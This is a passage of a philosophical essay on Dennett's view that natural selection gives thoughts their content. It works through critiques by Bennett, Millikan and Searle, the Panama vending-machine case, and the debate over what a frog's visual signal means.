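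Dennett rejected the choice, arguing that no system is perfectly purposeful, just as no bearing is frictionless. A perfectly purposeful system would always produce the response that suited its circumstances, and would do so because the response was suitable. Human beings come closer to this than most things do, and closer than natural selection, which will preserve a useful variation if one turns up but can't ensure that one will. Ringen had given the example of snails whose parasites castrate them, and thought that principles of optimal design predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett answered that they may equally fail to evolve it. The snails might then die out, and the parasites with them, or the two might continue in a fairly stable cycle of exploitation.

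He also denied that engineers differ in kind from selection. Some engineers, he said, are dull creatures of habit who adopt a good solution if it happens to occur to them, while others have brilliant insight into why one design is better than another. Engineers do vary in this way, but a difference from selection remains. In 1987 Dennett himself had written that representing reasons gives people foresight, a power that natural selection "wholly lacks". Even a dull engineer can reject a bridge on paper because it would fall down, but selection can act against a bad design only after some organism has had it.

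Ringen also claimed that biologists can establish what selection was for without asking what Mother Nature "had in mind". Dennett replied that in practice they have to make idealising assumptions about good design, much as people do when they interpret one another. That may well be how biologists discover functions, but it does not follow that the functions depend on those assumptions. Sober's definition refers only to causes and reproductive success. Ringen seems to be right on this point. Dennett loses little by conceding it, since a source of purposes that exists whether or not anyone adopts the intentional stance is better suited to ending the regress.

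In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett agrees that evolution and the mind are similar enough in the abstract for people to speak coherently of Mother Nature's plans. But he denies that anyone has to know about evolution to say what an animal believes, since people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anybody thought of natural selection. Dennett could reply that selection may give thoughts their content whether or not anyone knows it, just as people recognised water for centuries before they knew what it was made of. But Bennett's objection is effective against Dennett's 1987 claim that we can *identify* beliefs and perceptions only relative to the purposes that evolution has endorsed.

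Dennett brought in evolution mainly because it provides a standard of error. Bennett describes an animal that snaps up passing flies and sometimes gets a piece of bark blown by the wind. Saying that it mistook the bark for a fly requires grounds for thinking it was after flies rather than small dark things in general. The history of selection might supply those grounds, but so might the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it evidently wants flies. If it never meets flies or bark in any other setting, the question may remain open, but Bennett thinks this hardly matters so long as one can find mistakes elsewhere in its life.

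He suspects that Dennett has confused the claim that an animal's beliefs depend partly on its relations to its surroundings with the claim that they come from the purposes of something else. The first may be true even if the second is false. In reply, Dennett doubted that behaviour alone could settle such questions. One observer may see a single goal where another sees a collection of separate reflexes and regards "goal" as a name for the collection. This is a fair worry about simple animals, but less pressing for an animal that keeps finding new ways to get the same thing.

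Bennett uses evolution to explain why such predictions succeed. Suppose an animal has got food by running, swimming and climbing, guided by various smells and sounds, and can now get it only by digging. Why is its past behaviour any reason to expect it to dig? One answer is that selection preserved many different mechanisms in its ancestors because they helped them get food, so it is no coincidence that this animal has them all. But an animal that could learn which movements bring food would be equally predictable, even if, absurdly, it had never evolved. Bennett concludes that intentionality rests on evolution or learning, and that either is enough. Dennett said that he agreed and could not yet see how this differed from his own view. It differs because, on Bennett's account, we settle what the animal wants before we appeal to evolution.

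In 1994 Dennett still considered his 1987 chapter a "sound sketch" of how intentionality arose, and he complained that anti-Darwinism had led philosophers to dismiss his proposal. He thought that some of Darwin's popularisers had fed this attitude with misinformation. Misinformation cannot explain Bennett's resistance, since Bennett accepted the biology and used it. Dennett had offered a more interesting explanation in 1987, when he suspected that philosophers disliked what would follow if natural selection had designed us. We would have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, and where the evidence supported two accounts of what a mental state was for, there would be no further fact about which was right.

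## Whether there is a fact about what we mean

Dennett's suspicion about his opponents grew out of the vending machine example that Fodor had dismissed in 1985. His opponents accepted that a machine's owners settle what its states mean, but Dennett wanted to apply the same rules to people.

### A coin detector that moves to Panama

An American drinks machine contains a device that accepts US quarters and rejects other objects. A quarter normally puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q, which loosely means "US quarter here now". But certain worthless slugs, which he calls objects of kind K, put it into Q as reliably as quarters do. Engineers could build a stricter detector, but better counterfeits might then appear, and at some point further improvement would cost more than it saved.

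Quarters and slugs of kind K cause Q in the same way, so physics gives no reason to say that Q means "quarter" rather than "quarter or slug of kind K". Dennett thinks the only reason is that the device's designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters. This makes it an error to accept a slug or reject a good quarter.

Suppose the machine now goes to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell quarter-balboas dated between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. The same objects still produce the same physical state in the machine, but which of these events count as errors depends on how the machine came to be there.

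If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is its function from the first coin onwards. Dennett says its state is now a different one, QB, which means "quarter-balboa here now". This holds even if the new owner forgets to reset a counter that shows more than 1.4 million coins from the machine's years in America. But if the machine arrived by mistake or coincidence, Dennett says its first acceptance of a coin means nothing. Later acceptances will mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody notices how useful the machine is and starts using it.

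| Object accepted | In the United States | In Panama, chosen for the new job | In Panama by accident, first coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Error | Neither |
| Quarter-balboa | Error | Correct | Neither |
| Slug of kind K | Error | Error | Neither |

Nothing inside the machine has changed. An engineer who examined it in Panama would find no difference between it and one the Panamanian government had specially ordered.

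Dennett's verdict on the machine that arrives by accident is doubtful. He presents his treatment of the machine as Millikan's too, and she bases functions on history. A smoke alarm that falls off a lorry in a foreign country is still a smoke alarm. By the same reasoning, the stray coin detector still has the function of detecting US quarters, so it makes an error when it accepts its first quarter-balboa. This matters for the human case because Dennett's example is a person who turns up in strange surroundings that nobody chose him for.

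### Jones and the word "glug"

Dennett imagines that Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Jones is then moved to a planet exactly like Earth except that it has schmorses instead of horses. Only trained biologists with special equipment can tell the two animals apart. Dennett borrowed the idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who described a "Twin Earth" where the liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical composition.

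When Jones first meets a schmorse, he may mistakenly think it is a horse or correctly think it is a schmorse. We cannot tell which from his words, because the inhabitants of the planet call schmorses "horses". Dennett's opponents would say that Jones must really be in one state or the other, however hard it is to find out which, unless the shock of the move has left him in neither. Dennett says that anyone who finds this view irresistible believes in original intentionality.

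On the day he arrives, Jones seems simply to have made a mistake. He learned to recognise horses by meeting horses, and nothing has since given his thoughts a new object. But if he stays for thirty years, and breeds and rides schmorses, it becomes odd to say that he is wrong every time he looks into the stable. His thoughts need not have stopped being about horses on any particular day. The example therefore supports Dennett better in the years between than on the day he arrives.

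His other human example involves no journey. A tribe has a word, "glug", for the invisible, explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. All the gas they have found is methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, another gas made of hydrogen and carbon, and they call it "glug" too. They are right if "glug" means any gas of this chemical family, and wrong if it means only methane.

The tribe knows no chemistry, and nothing in its past behaviour or present habits favours either reading. The laws of nature don't favour one either, since methane and the wider family of gases are both natural kinds. If the visitor teaches them some chemistry, they will have to start using the word one way or the other. Dennett holds that until then there is no fact about what they believe when they say "Glug!", not just that nobody can find it out. Putnam and others who think content is always definite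 would hold that some further fact settles the question, although they disagree about whether the tribe can know this fact any better than the visitor can.

Here Dennett's view is more plausible than theirs. The tribe's word has served every purpose anyone had for it, and none of those purposes required distinguishing the two gases. Anyone who insists that the word nevertheless meant exactly one of them would have to say what makes it so.

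### Frogs, pellets and false alarms

All these cases raise the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state means "fly", and is therefore sometimes wrong, rather than "fly or pellet", which would make it always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the problem with a deliberately crude theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that a small fox makes Joan think there is a cat. Since such foxes are among the causes of her thought, the theory implies that the thought means "cat or small fox" and that Joan has made no mistake. The same holds for any other apparent error, because whatever caused it becomes part of what the thought means.

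Dretske used a doorbell to explain the difficulty. When somebody presses the button, the ringing indicates that the button is down. When a short circuit causes the ringing, it does not indicate this, even if someone in the house concludes that the button is down. Dretske called this kind of indication "natural meaning", and it can never be false. To allow for falsehood, he needed a notion of what the bell is supposed to indicate. The people who installed the bell can provide that for the bell, but not for an animal.

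The frog became philosophers' standard animal example after Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published a study in 1959 of the signals its eye sends to its brain. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from its eye is false if it means that a fly is approaching, but true if it means only that a dark patch is moving across the retina. In the second case, the mistake happens somewhere later in the brain. But one can reinterpret the later states in the same way, adding "or pellet" to the meaning of each, until the frog never makes a mistake.

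Dennett thought the only way to stop this was to assume something about what the mechanism is for. Fodor looked for a solution that did not rely on evolution, and Dretske appealed to learning, but Dennett thought both attempts failed. He also thought Fodor and Dretske were asking for too much precision. To show why, he took an example from Valentino Braitenberg, who wondered why so many animals, from fish to humans, have special wiring that responds to shapes with left-right symmetry.

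Before people built churches and bridges, hardly anything in the landscape looked symmetrical in this way except an animal facing the observer. Braitenberg suggested that the wiring is for detecting such animals. A fish whose detector responds will turn towards the source and prepare to flee, which makes sense if the shape belongs to a predator.

Dennett takes the detector to signal something like "someone is looking at you", rather than only a symmetrical pattern on the retina, because the more cautious reading ignores what the detector is for. On his reading, the detector gives a false alarm when something harmless produces the pattern. An engineer designing a predator detector for a fish might choose exactly this one, since its speed and its ability to pick out a fairly well hidden predator outweigh a few false alarms. But the animal that is looking may also be a rival or a mate, so "predator"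 and "predator, rival or mate" are also candidates. Dennett says that the only principled basis for choosing among them is whatever support each gets from the detector's normal use.

### No authority and no deeper fact

Dennett thinks two things follow if people get their meanings from natural selection the way the machine gets its meanings from its owners. The first is that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean. The meaning of the machine's state changed while its insides stayed the same, so the machine could not have detected the change however well it monitored itself. The same could in principle happen to a person.

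The indeterminacy of content is the thesis that rival readings of a state can be equally good, with no fact to decide between them. Dennett grants that what a thing is for is sometimes obvious, and he does not say that every thought is indeterminate. But natural selection left no written plans, so he thinks nothing decides between two well-supported accounts of a function. There is then no fact about what the state is for, and so no fact about what it means.

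Dennett does not think that written plans would help much anyway. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. The maker's intention is a historical fact, but Dennett denies that it settles what the object is, just as many literary critics deny that an author's intention settles what a poem means. He says the same of the intention of the man with the Pepsi franchise, who may be a fool.

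This is hard to reconcile with what Dennett said about the machine. He held that the franchise-holder's choice was enough to make the machine's response to the first quarter-balboa correct, whereas the response would have been meaningless if the machine had arrived by accident. If such a choice settles what the machine is for, there is a historical fact about its function. If it does not, Dennett should not have given different verdicts in the two cases. He assumes that the choice settles the function when he argues that meaning depends on something outside the machine, but rejects that assumption when he argues that nothing finally determines meaning.

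Dennett thought that Burge accepted the first consequence and resisted the second. Burge's claim that content depends partly on surroundings did not surprise Dennett, since it is true even of coin detectors. In one of Burge's examples, a person normally enters a certain state because of one visible property but sometimes because of another. Dennett pointed out that one could replace the person with the vending machine, and the two properties with the two coins, without changing the argument. But Burge assumed throughout that there is a fact about exactly what the person's state means. Psychologists explain behaviour by attributing contents, and Burge saw no good reason to treat those contents as second-class.

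In reply, Dennett noted that Burge relied on David Marr's theory of vision, which works out what each stage of visual processing represents by assuming that the system is well designed to supply useful information. One can always interpret a state as true by adding alternatives to its content, but we don't do so because the longer content would be less useful. Dennett uses the vending machine to argue that usefulness is not a definite, objective matter. But the example supports this only because different owners want different things from the machine. What keeps a frog alive does not depend on what any owner wants, so this part of the argument does not obviously apply to animals.

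Kripke resisted the first consequence. In discussing "plus", he contrasted addition with "quus", an invented operation that gives the same answers as addition for every sum a person has done so far but different answers for some others. He thought the designer's intention determines what counts as a malfunction in a machine, but he would not say the same of a person, because it seemed bizarre to him that she might not know directly that she means plus. Kripke wrote this while setting out an argument on Wittgenstein's behalf, so it was not strictly a statement of his own view, though he admitted some sympathy with it.

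Millikan calls the belief in such privileged knowledge "meaning rationalism", and Dennett agrees with her that it must be rejected. He says that people must give up either this belief or the view that they are products of natural selection. They may lose less than it seems by giving up meaning rationalism. When Jones says that he is thinking about a horse, his report uses the same concept as his thought. If life on the other planet gradually changes what that concept is about, the report changes in the same way and remains true. But Jones would lose the ability to tell by introspection alone that what he was thinking about had changed.

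### Whether "derived" implies "indeterminate"

Dennett wrote in 1987 that our intentionality comes from natural selection and is "hence" open to indeterminacy. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett says he does not know what justifies the "hence". He agrees with Dennett that there is no hidden fact where no evidence could settle whether an animal believes one thing or another. But he does not see what this has to do with where beliefs come from. Even someone who held, with Descartes, that the mind is separate from the body could accept that some thoughts are vague.

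Bennett is right about this. A shopping list has derived content, but the word "milk" on it is no less definite than the writer's thought. Derived content will be indeterminate if its source is indeterminate or does not fully settle that content. Dennett therefore needs a separate argument that natural selection is indeterminate in the relevant way.

The vending machine cannot supply one, and Bennett lists several reasons for distrusting it. The wishes of a machine's owners can change during its working life, but an individual animal's evolutionary origins cannot. The machine is also so simple that we can say it makes no errors without having to say the same of creatures with complicated behaviour. It also lacks a suitable goal. If its goal were to get rid of bottles of drink, either coin would serve equally well, and accepting either one would not be a mistake.

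Dennett replied in 1993 that he had chosen a very simple device so that nobody would dispute what to say about it. What counts as an error in it obviously depends on its users' purposes. He then challenged believers in deeper facts to say which features of a more complicated case make other principles apply. The challenge is fair, and McCarthy had already suggested an answer in his 1986 letter, that complexity itself rules out rival readings.

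### McCarthy's argument from codes

McCarthy based his claim that double readings of artefacts are rare on a comparison with coded messages. He thought such readings occur only when the problem has some symmetry. In a simple substitution code, each letter stands for another. Although there are an enormous number of such codes, a message almost never has more than one sensible decoding unless it is very short. A wrong guess that makes sense of the first few words produces nonsense further on, because the same substitutions have to work throughout the message.

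The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s how improbable a second solution to a cipher is when the key is much shorter than the message. Philosophers sometimes imagine a chemistry textbook that is also a novel in some other language. McCarthy said such a book was about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules had rushed away from his nose. He thought a reasonably elaborate robot would likewise have only one intentional interpretation, because that interpretation would have to make sense of so many states and actions at once. Objects produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never have an interesting interpretation.

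He also gave two exceptions and left Dennett to find the second solution to each. One was the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit", which means that the prisoner is dead and said nothing. Replacing "mort" with "fort" gives a second solution, in which the prisoner is strong and said nothing. The coded message fits both solutions because "m" occurs only once in the sentence and "f" does not occur at all.

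Dennett's own examples have the same structure. The two coins are alike in every respect that affects the machine, and the two gases would be alike in every respect that affects the tribe. McCarthy's argument therefore shows that these cases are special and leave most of the interpretation unaffected, but not that they are impossible. Nobody could equally well interpret the tribe's talk of marsh gas as talk of cookery. A small ambiguity can still matter a great deal, as it would to the prisoner.

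McCarthy's letter contains a real-life example of the same kind, although he told the story for other reasons. His thirteen-month-old son, Timothy, said "wah-wah" when he saw a dog, a cat or another ground animal, when he saw an animal in a book or on television, and when he heard barking. McCarthy wrote that "dog" was only one of the word's meanings. It would be strange to insist that Timothy had one exact class of things in mind and was wrong whenever he used the word for anything else. As he learned more words and used them for more purposes, his parents would have had more reason to prefer one reading. This fits both McCarthy's claim about complexity and Dennett's claim about "glug".

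### Millikan's reading of Mother Nature

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan asks how she and Dennett can disagree about whether thoughts have definite contents when both think natural selection is essential to understanding the mind. She traces the disagreement to whether the intentional stance is more basic than what Dennett calls the design stance, the method of predicting that a thing will do what it was designed to do. She thinks the design stance is more basic. According to her, Dennett thinks the intentional stance is, and that people have to use it even to work out what natural selection designed something for, so whatever freedom of interpretation it allows will affect natural functions too.

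Millikan starts by asking why anyone should trust the intentional stance. An observer who sees an animal behave sensibly a few times expects it to behave sensibly in new situations. Millikan compares this with looking at a small corner of a sheet of paper where the ink marks resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. The resemblance is no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm, unless somebody made it as a map. In the same way, a few sensible actions are a reason to expect more only if the animal behaved that way because something designed it to be rational, and not by accident.

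The intentional stance is useful for animals that respond to the same immediate stimulus in different ways according to the wider situation. Good design is not enough, since tortoises have done extremely well by growing a shell and withdrawing into it, but they are not clever. Millikan thinks that the ability to vary responses in this way is far too complicated to have arisen without selection. If so, asking how definite an animal's thoughts are leads back to asking how definite the facts are about what natural selection favoured.

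She warns against confusing this with the question of how much anyone can find out, writing that "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." Biologists may never discover why some extinct animal had a crest on its head, but there were still reasons why the crest spread. This is a strong objection to Dennett's remark that there is no fact about a function when more than one interpretation has good support. How well an interpretation is supported depends on the evidence available to interpreters, who may lack the evidence that would decide the question.

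Millikan also thinks Dennett took the wrong model of indeterminacy from Quine. Quine argued that words get their meanings from their connections with one another, so a translator who changes the reading of one word can compensate by changing the readings of others. Two complete translations might then fit all the evidence and still disagree. This indeterminacy is holistic because it affects a whole system of meanings at once. Millikan doubts Quine's theory even for people, and she says it certainly cannot apply to natural selection, which has no beliefs and draws no inferences. If it is unclear what one organ is for, the unclarity cannot spread to other organs, because natural selection has no network of beliefs through which it could spread.

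She accepts that selection does not always favour exactly one thing. A climate that alternates between cold and warm periods may favour a different form of the same trait in each. A peacock's tail has to both help it fly and attract mates, so its shape is a compromise. Similarly, a sense organ might carry two slightly different kinds of information for two purposes, which would make its signals ambiguous. She expects such problems to affect only the trait in question and leave other meanings unchanged.

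Dennett and Millikan differ most clearly over traits that acquire a new use. Dennett had compared the transported vending machine with the panda's thumb, an enlarged wrist bone that the panda uses as a thumb, which the biologist Stephen Jay Gould had made famous. Dennett says that it is "no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb", and that calling it a thumb is merely an interpretation that is unlikely to cause trouble. Millikan's general answer is that a trait with a new use normally comes under selection for that use, because animals with worse versions do less well. She allows that for a time the trait's function may be unclear, or it may have both the old function and the new one, but she considers this unimportant.

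People can also have confused thoughts in conditions their minds did not evolve to handle. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, but the viewer sees only one scene, and it may be unclear which picture she is seeing. Kripke described a more intellectual confusion, in which a character named Pierre grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London and concludes that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city. Dennett uses Pierre to argue that talk of beliefs is an idealisation that fails in hard cases. Millikan says that Pierre's ability to keep track of a single thing has failed, as anyone's might with identical twins. His thoughts about London are confused, but that is no reason to doubt what he means by other words.

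Dennett described his opponents as holding that even a badly confused person has some particular set of beliefs that interpreters cannot discover. Millikan thinks that someone can firmly believe in facts about content without holding this. Such a person can allow that some mental states have no content and others have no definite content, as long as they hold that there is a fact about which states are which.

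This brings the two philosophers closer together, since both can say that "glug" is indeterminate. Millikan notes that Dennett wavers between saying that there *may* be no deeper facts to settle what people mean and saying that there *are* none, and she asks him which he believes. If he holds only the weaker view, they differ mainly about how common the unsettled cases are. They still disagree about why the other cases are settled. Dennett thinks a case is settled when the intentional stance gives a stable answer, while Millikan thinks the history of selection and learning settles it whether or not anyone takes up a stance.

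Millikan's position also shows that Dennett's two consequences do not have to go together. She agrees with him that people lack privileged access to their meanings, because they cannot discover the history of selection by introspection, but she still holds that most thoughts have quite definite contents.

### What the frog's signal means

Even a complete and definite history of selection may not settle what a signal represents, because selection works through a chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary population of antelopes in which a change in haemoglobin spread because it increased oxygen uptake. This let the animals reach higher ground, where they found richer pasture, became healthier and had more offspring. Every link in the chain helped the change to spread. The frog's visual system has a similar history. It responded to small, dark, moving things,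 which helped frogs catch them, eat and breed. Both the dark shape and the food are part of that history, so a theory of content needs a way to determine which of them the signal represents.

Millikan decides what the signal means by looking at the mechanism that uses it, which flicks out the tongue. She asks what had to be true when this mechanism helped the frog's ancestors. There had to be food in the right place, so the signal means something like "frog food here now", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. The signal does not mean that a shadow is crossing the retina, because shadows did not feed the frog's ancestors. Millikan admits that this leaves some vagueness. The frog's success could be explained by the presence of a fly, something nutritious, or certain protein molecules, and she doubts that there is a principled way to choose among these descriptions.

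Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the signal, and at what it evolved to respond to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. Frogs could detect a certain combination of size, darkness and movement, so Neander concludes that the signal means roughly "small, dark, moving thing here". On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly, even though it gets no food.

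This revives the reading that Dennett considered too cautious, but Neander can avoid the difficulties he saw in it. One was that the signal might mean only a pattern on the retina. She replies that the visual system responds to objects by responding to patterns of light, not the other way round, and that selection favoured it for responding to the objects. Dennett's other worry was that a cautious reading leaves no room for error. But a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Its visual system then produces the signal in response to things that are not small, dark and moving, so by Neander's standard the signal is false.

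The two accounts also differ about a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's account, the state represents the absence of snorf, a result she accepts, while on Neander's it represents red.

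Pietroski thinks that Millikan's answer must be wrong, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Millikan's answer, the kimu would be thinking about something it could not recognise even when standing in front of it, which is an extreme form of the loss of authority that Dennett predicted. The example counts against how Millikan derives the content of simple perceptual states from their history, but not against her claim that the history is definite, which Neander also accepts.

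Other philosophers have proposed other contents for the frog's signal. Nicholas Agar suggests "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes everything that helped the mechanism to spread. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that existing accounts all fail to solve the problem and that a theory tied more closely to explanation can do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Artiga favours "there's a fly". None of these disagreements is about what happened to the ancestors of frogs. Their persistence is some evidence for Dennett's view that nothing further makes one answer correct, but it may equally mean that philosophers have not yet found the right theory.

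Frogs are a poor guide to what people mean. Egan points out in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander restricts her theory to low-level processes that do not involve concepts, so it does not cover what Jones means by "horse". Unlike a frog with its signal, a person can use the concept of a horse to draw conclusions, ask an expert, and withdraw a claim after learning that the animal was a schmorse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's content is indeterminate in a fairly harmless way, rather like vagueness, and that there are good reasons to think human beliefs and desires do not share the problem. McCarthy's comparison with codes suggests the same difference, because each further use of a concept is another chance for a wrong interpretation to fail.

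## Searle's reply that evolution has no purposes

Searle thinks evolution has no purposes from which human thoughts could have got their content. He even denies that natural selection gave the frog's eye a function, though philosophers who disagree about what the frog's signal means usually agree that it did.

### As-if intentionality

Searle distinguishes as-if intentionality from both the intrinsic intentionality of thoughts and the derived intentionality of things like shopping lists. Someone who says that a river wants to reach the sea is attributing as-if intentionality to it. The river has no wants of its own and nobody has given it any, so Searle considers this only a way of speaking, not a weak form of intentionality.

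In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle observes that everything follows the laws of nature, so anything will behave as if it were intelligent under some description. This includes thermostats, pocket calculators and waterfalls. If such as-if descriptions were enough for having a mind, almost everything would have one.

Searle puts the purposes of evolution in the same category. People once explained eyes and wings as the work of a designer. According to Searle, Darwin's major contribution was to replace purpose in these explanations with blind natural processes. He considers the purposes that seem built into organisms an illusion, except where an organism has conscious aims of its own.

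Dennett recalls that Searle told him in debates at Rutgers in 1986 and Buenos Aires in 1989 that he had Darwin backwards, and that Searle thought looking for free-floating rationales was a travesty of Darwinian thinking. In support of his own view, Dennett quotes a 1910 passage by the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey accepted that evolution is matter in motion, but pointed out that this motion cumulatively achieves ends. He thought that anyone who admits this has admitted purpose in the only objective sense of the word. Searle and Dewey could agree about every event in the history of life and still disagree about whether that history contains purposes, so Searle needs a reason to deny that it does.

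### Hearts, screwdrivers and what people value

Searle bases this reply on a general theory of functions. He calls an object's mass intrinsic because it does not depend on anyone's attitude to the object. The same object may also be a bathtub, but only because people use it or regard it as one, so Searle calls that feature observer-relative. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* explains that he draws this distinction to fit tools and social institutions into a physical world whose basic objects have no functions.

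In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) extends the theory from tools to organs. He accepts that hearts pump blood and that this helps keep animals alive, but he thinks calling pumping the heart's *function* adds no further fact about the heart. It relates these facts to something people value, in this case survival. If people valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better. If they valued death above all else, they would say that one function of cancer is to hasten it.

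Dennett found this absurd. In his 1993 *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argued that Searle's view implies that aeroplane wings are really for flying but eagles' wings are not. If one biologist says that eagles' wings are adaptations for flight and another says that they are display racks for decorative feathers, he claimed, then on Searle's view neither is closer to the truth.

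This is unfair to the position Searle stated in 1995. Searle distinguishes what depends on observers from what is a matter of opinion. An object is a screwdriver only because of how people treat it, yet anyone who denies that it is a screwdriver is wrong. Likewise, he says that once biologists assume that survival and reproduction are what matter, they can discover that the heart's function is to pump blood.

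Dennett also thought his vending machine was a problem for Searle. Panamanians might gradually come to rely on a stray American coin detector without anyone deciding to give it a new function. Searle allows for this too, since he says people can impose functions unconsciously. He thinks money may have developed that way.

### The charge of circularity

Searle's theory of functions leads to an objection to every account that bases content on function:

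1. Nothing has a function except in relation to observers who value some outcome.
2. Observers who value an outcome, or regard something as serving it, already have states with content.
3. So there are no functions unless some minds already have content.
4. Therefore minds cannot originally have got their content from functions.

Searle supports the second step by noting that although being a screwdriver depends on observers, *thinking* that something is a screwdriver does not, because the thought is a fact about the thinker. He adds that an object can have an observer-relative feature only if it first seems to somebody to have it. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, published almost twenty years later, Searle (2014) applies the same idea to consciousness, which creates observer-relative things but is not itself observer-relative.

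Searle's argument allows one mind to assign functions to another system's states, as the sleeper did for her robot. But it rules out functions as the source of content for the first minds, because there was nobody to assign them. This is awkward for Dennett, who held that an explanation of content must end in something without content, and chose natural selection because it has no thoughts. Searle objects that something without thoughts has no purposes either, and that the appearance of purpose comes from the people describing it.

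Millikan and Neander also base content on function, so the argument would also refute their theories. The argument depends on its first step, which a philosopher who thinks that hearts had functions before anyone valued anything will reject. Searle believes he can do without functions because he has another account of where content comes from.

### Searle's alternative

Searle calls his position biological naturalism. He holds that processes among nerve cells cause mental states, and that those states are features of the brain. He compares them with digestion and the secretion of enzymes, so he is not defending an immaterial soul. But he thinks consciousness exists only from the point of view of the person who has it, and that no description of causes and behaviour captures that.

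Searle holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious. A man's memory of his childhood home is about the house even when he isn't thinking of it, because he could bring it to mind. Dennett calls this the Connection Principle and quotes Searle as applying it to all unconscious intentional states. The principle excludes many states that psychologists describe as representations. David Marr, for example, thought that the brain builds a kind of sketch of the visible scene at an early stage of vision. Nobody can become conscious of this sketch, so for Searle it is about the scene only in the as-if sense.

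Searle accepts that brains evolved. He writes in his 1995 book that natural selection produces nervous systems, that some of these cause consciousness, and that intentionality comes with consciousness. He also uses survival to defend common sense, arguing that our species would not have survived if people's everyday beliefs about what happens when a huge rock falls on someone were wrong. So evolution can explain why there are creatures with thoughts and why many of those thoughts are true, but he denies that it explains what makes a thought about rocks be about rocks.

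Searle extends the Chinese room argument to causal accounts of belief. He imagines a scientist who lists every causal relation that connects a believer with water and wetness, without using any mental terms. Searle says that a system could stand in all those relations and still not believe that water is wet. He thinks an evolutionary account would fail in the same way, and he asks what such an account would look like for his belief that Flaubert was a better novelist than Balzac. That belief is a hard case for theories like Millikan's, because comparing French novelists did not help our ancestors reproduce. Defenders of such theories have to explain how complicated beliefs get their content from simpler abilities that selection favoured.

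Searle's own account does no better on the question that divides Millikan and Neander. He says that the brain causes intentionality, but not what makes a brain state represent a horse rather than something that is either a horse or a schmorse. Fodor wrote that if aboutness is real, it must really be something else, and Searle answers that it is real and is not something else. He may be right, but his answer does not help to settle a borderline case.

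Searle treats consciousness as something a creature either has or lacks, and he admits that he has no idea whether crabs or snails have it. Scientists might find one state in a spider's nervous system that tracks the position of a fly in the web and another that tracks the best route to it. On Searle's view, these states can represent the fly and the route if the spider is conscious. If it is not, the scientists are speaking metaphorically, however well their description predicts what the spider does. Dennett asked how they could tell whether their description is literal or metaphorical. Searle leaves it to brain research to find out which animals are conscious, but his view makes the meaning of a well-understood mechanism depend on a fact that may be very hard to discover.

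Much of the dispute stems from a disagreement about consciousness. Dennett accepts that consciousness is important but thinks it developed out of simpler kinds of intentionality, while Searle thinks there is no real intentionality without it. They argued about minds and machines in the New York Review of Books in 1982, after Searle reviewed an essay collection Dennett had edited with Douglas Hofstadter. They argued there again in 1995, when Searle accused Dennett of denying that conscious experience exists.

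### Whether selection could favour the missing ingredient

Natural selection can favour a brain only for what it does, such as finding food or avoiding predators. Two animals whose brains produce exactly the same behaviour and use the same resources will leave the same number of offspring. If Searle's intrinsic intentionality is something beyond what a brain does, selection could not have favoured it. It would then be a mystery why humans have it, and why a robot that behaves as they do must lack it.

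Dennett's 1993 review comes close to this argument when it discusses one of Searle's thought experiments. Doctors treat a patient who is going blind by replacing parts of her failing brain with silicon chips, until no brain is left. Searle describes three possible outcomes. Her mental life might continue unchanged. She might stay conscious but become paralysed, so that the doctors give her up for dead. Or her consciousness might slowly fade while her body behaves as usual, and she would hear her own voice say that she sees a red object when she sees nothing. Searle takes the three cases together to show that behaviour and consciousness can each occur without the other.

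Dennett objects that in the case of fading consciousness, the chips may have produced a second consciousness that has taken over the patient's body, and that nothing in Searle's description rules this out. He also argues that Searle contradicts himself, because later in the same book Searle suggests that consciousness evolved partly because it makes creatures more flexible, sensitive and creative than unconscious mechanisms would be. If so, a body that still shows all its old flexibility is probably conscious, and behaviour is good evidence of a mind.

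However, Searle can consistently hold that selection could have favoured consciousness for the flexible behaviour it produced in our ancestors, and that an unconscious device could in principle have produced the same behaviour. A metal pump can circulate blood, but selection still favoured hearts for circulating it, because hearts were what animals had. Selection can act on an ingredient if it makes a difference in the brains that have it. Searle thinks consciousness does make a difference, and he lists epiphenomenalism, the view that conscious states have no effects, among the false theories of the mind.

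If conscious thoughts spread because they guided behaviour well, there was selection for them in Sober's sense. Searle's answer commits him to accepting this as a fact about the past that no observer created. He could still deny that this history gives the thoughts their content, just as the history of hearts does not make them muscular.

### What the black boxes explain

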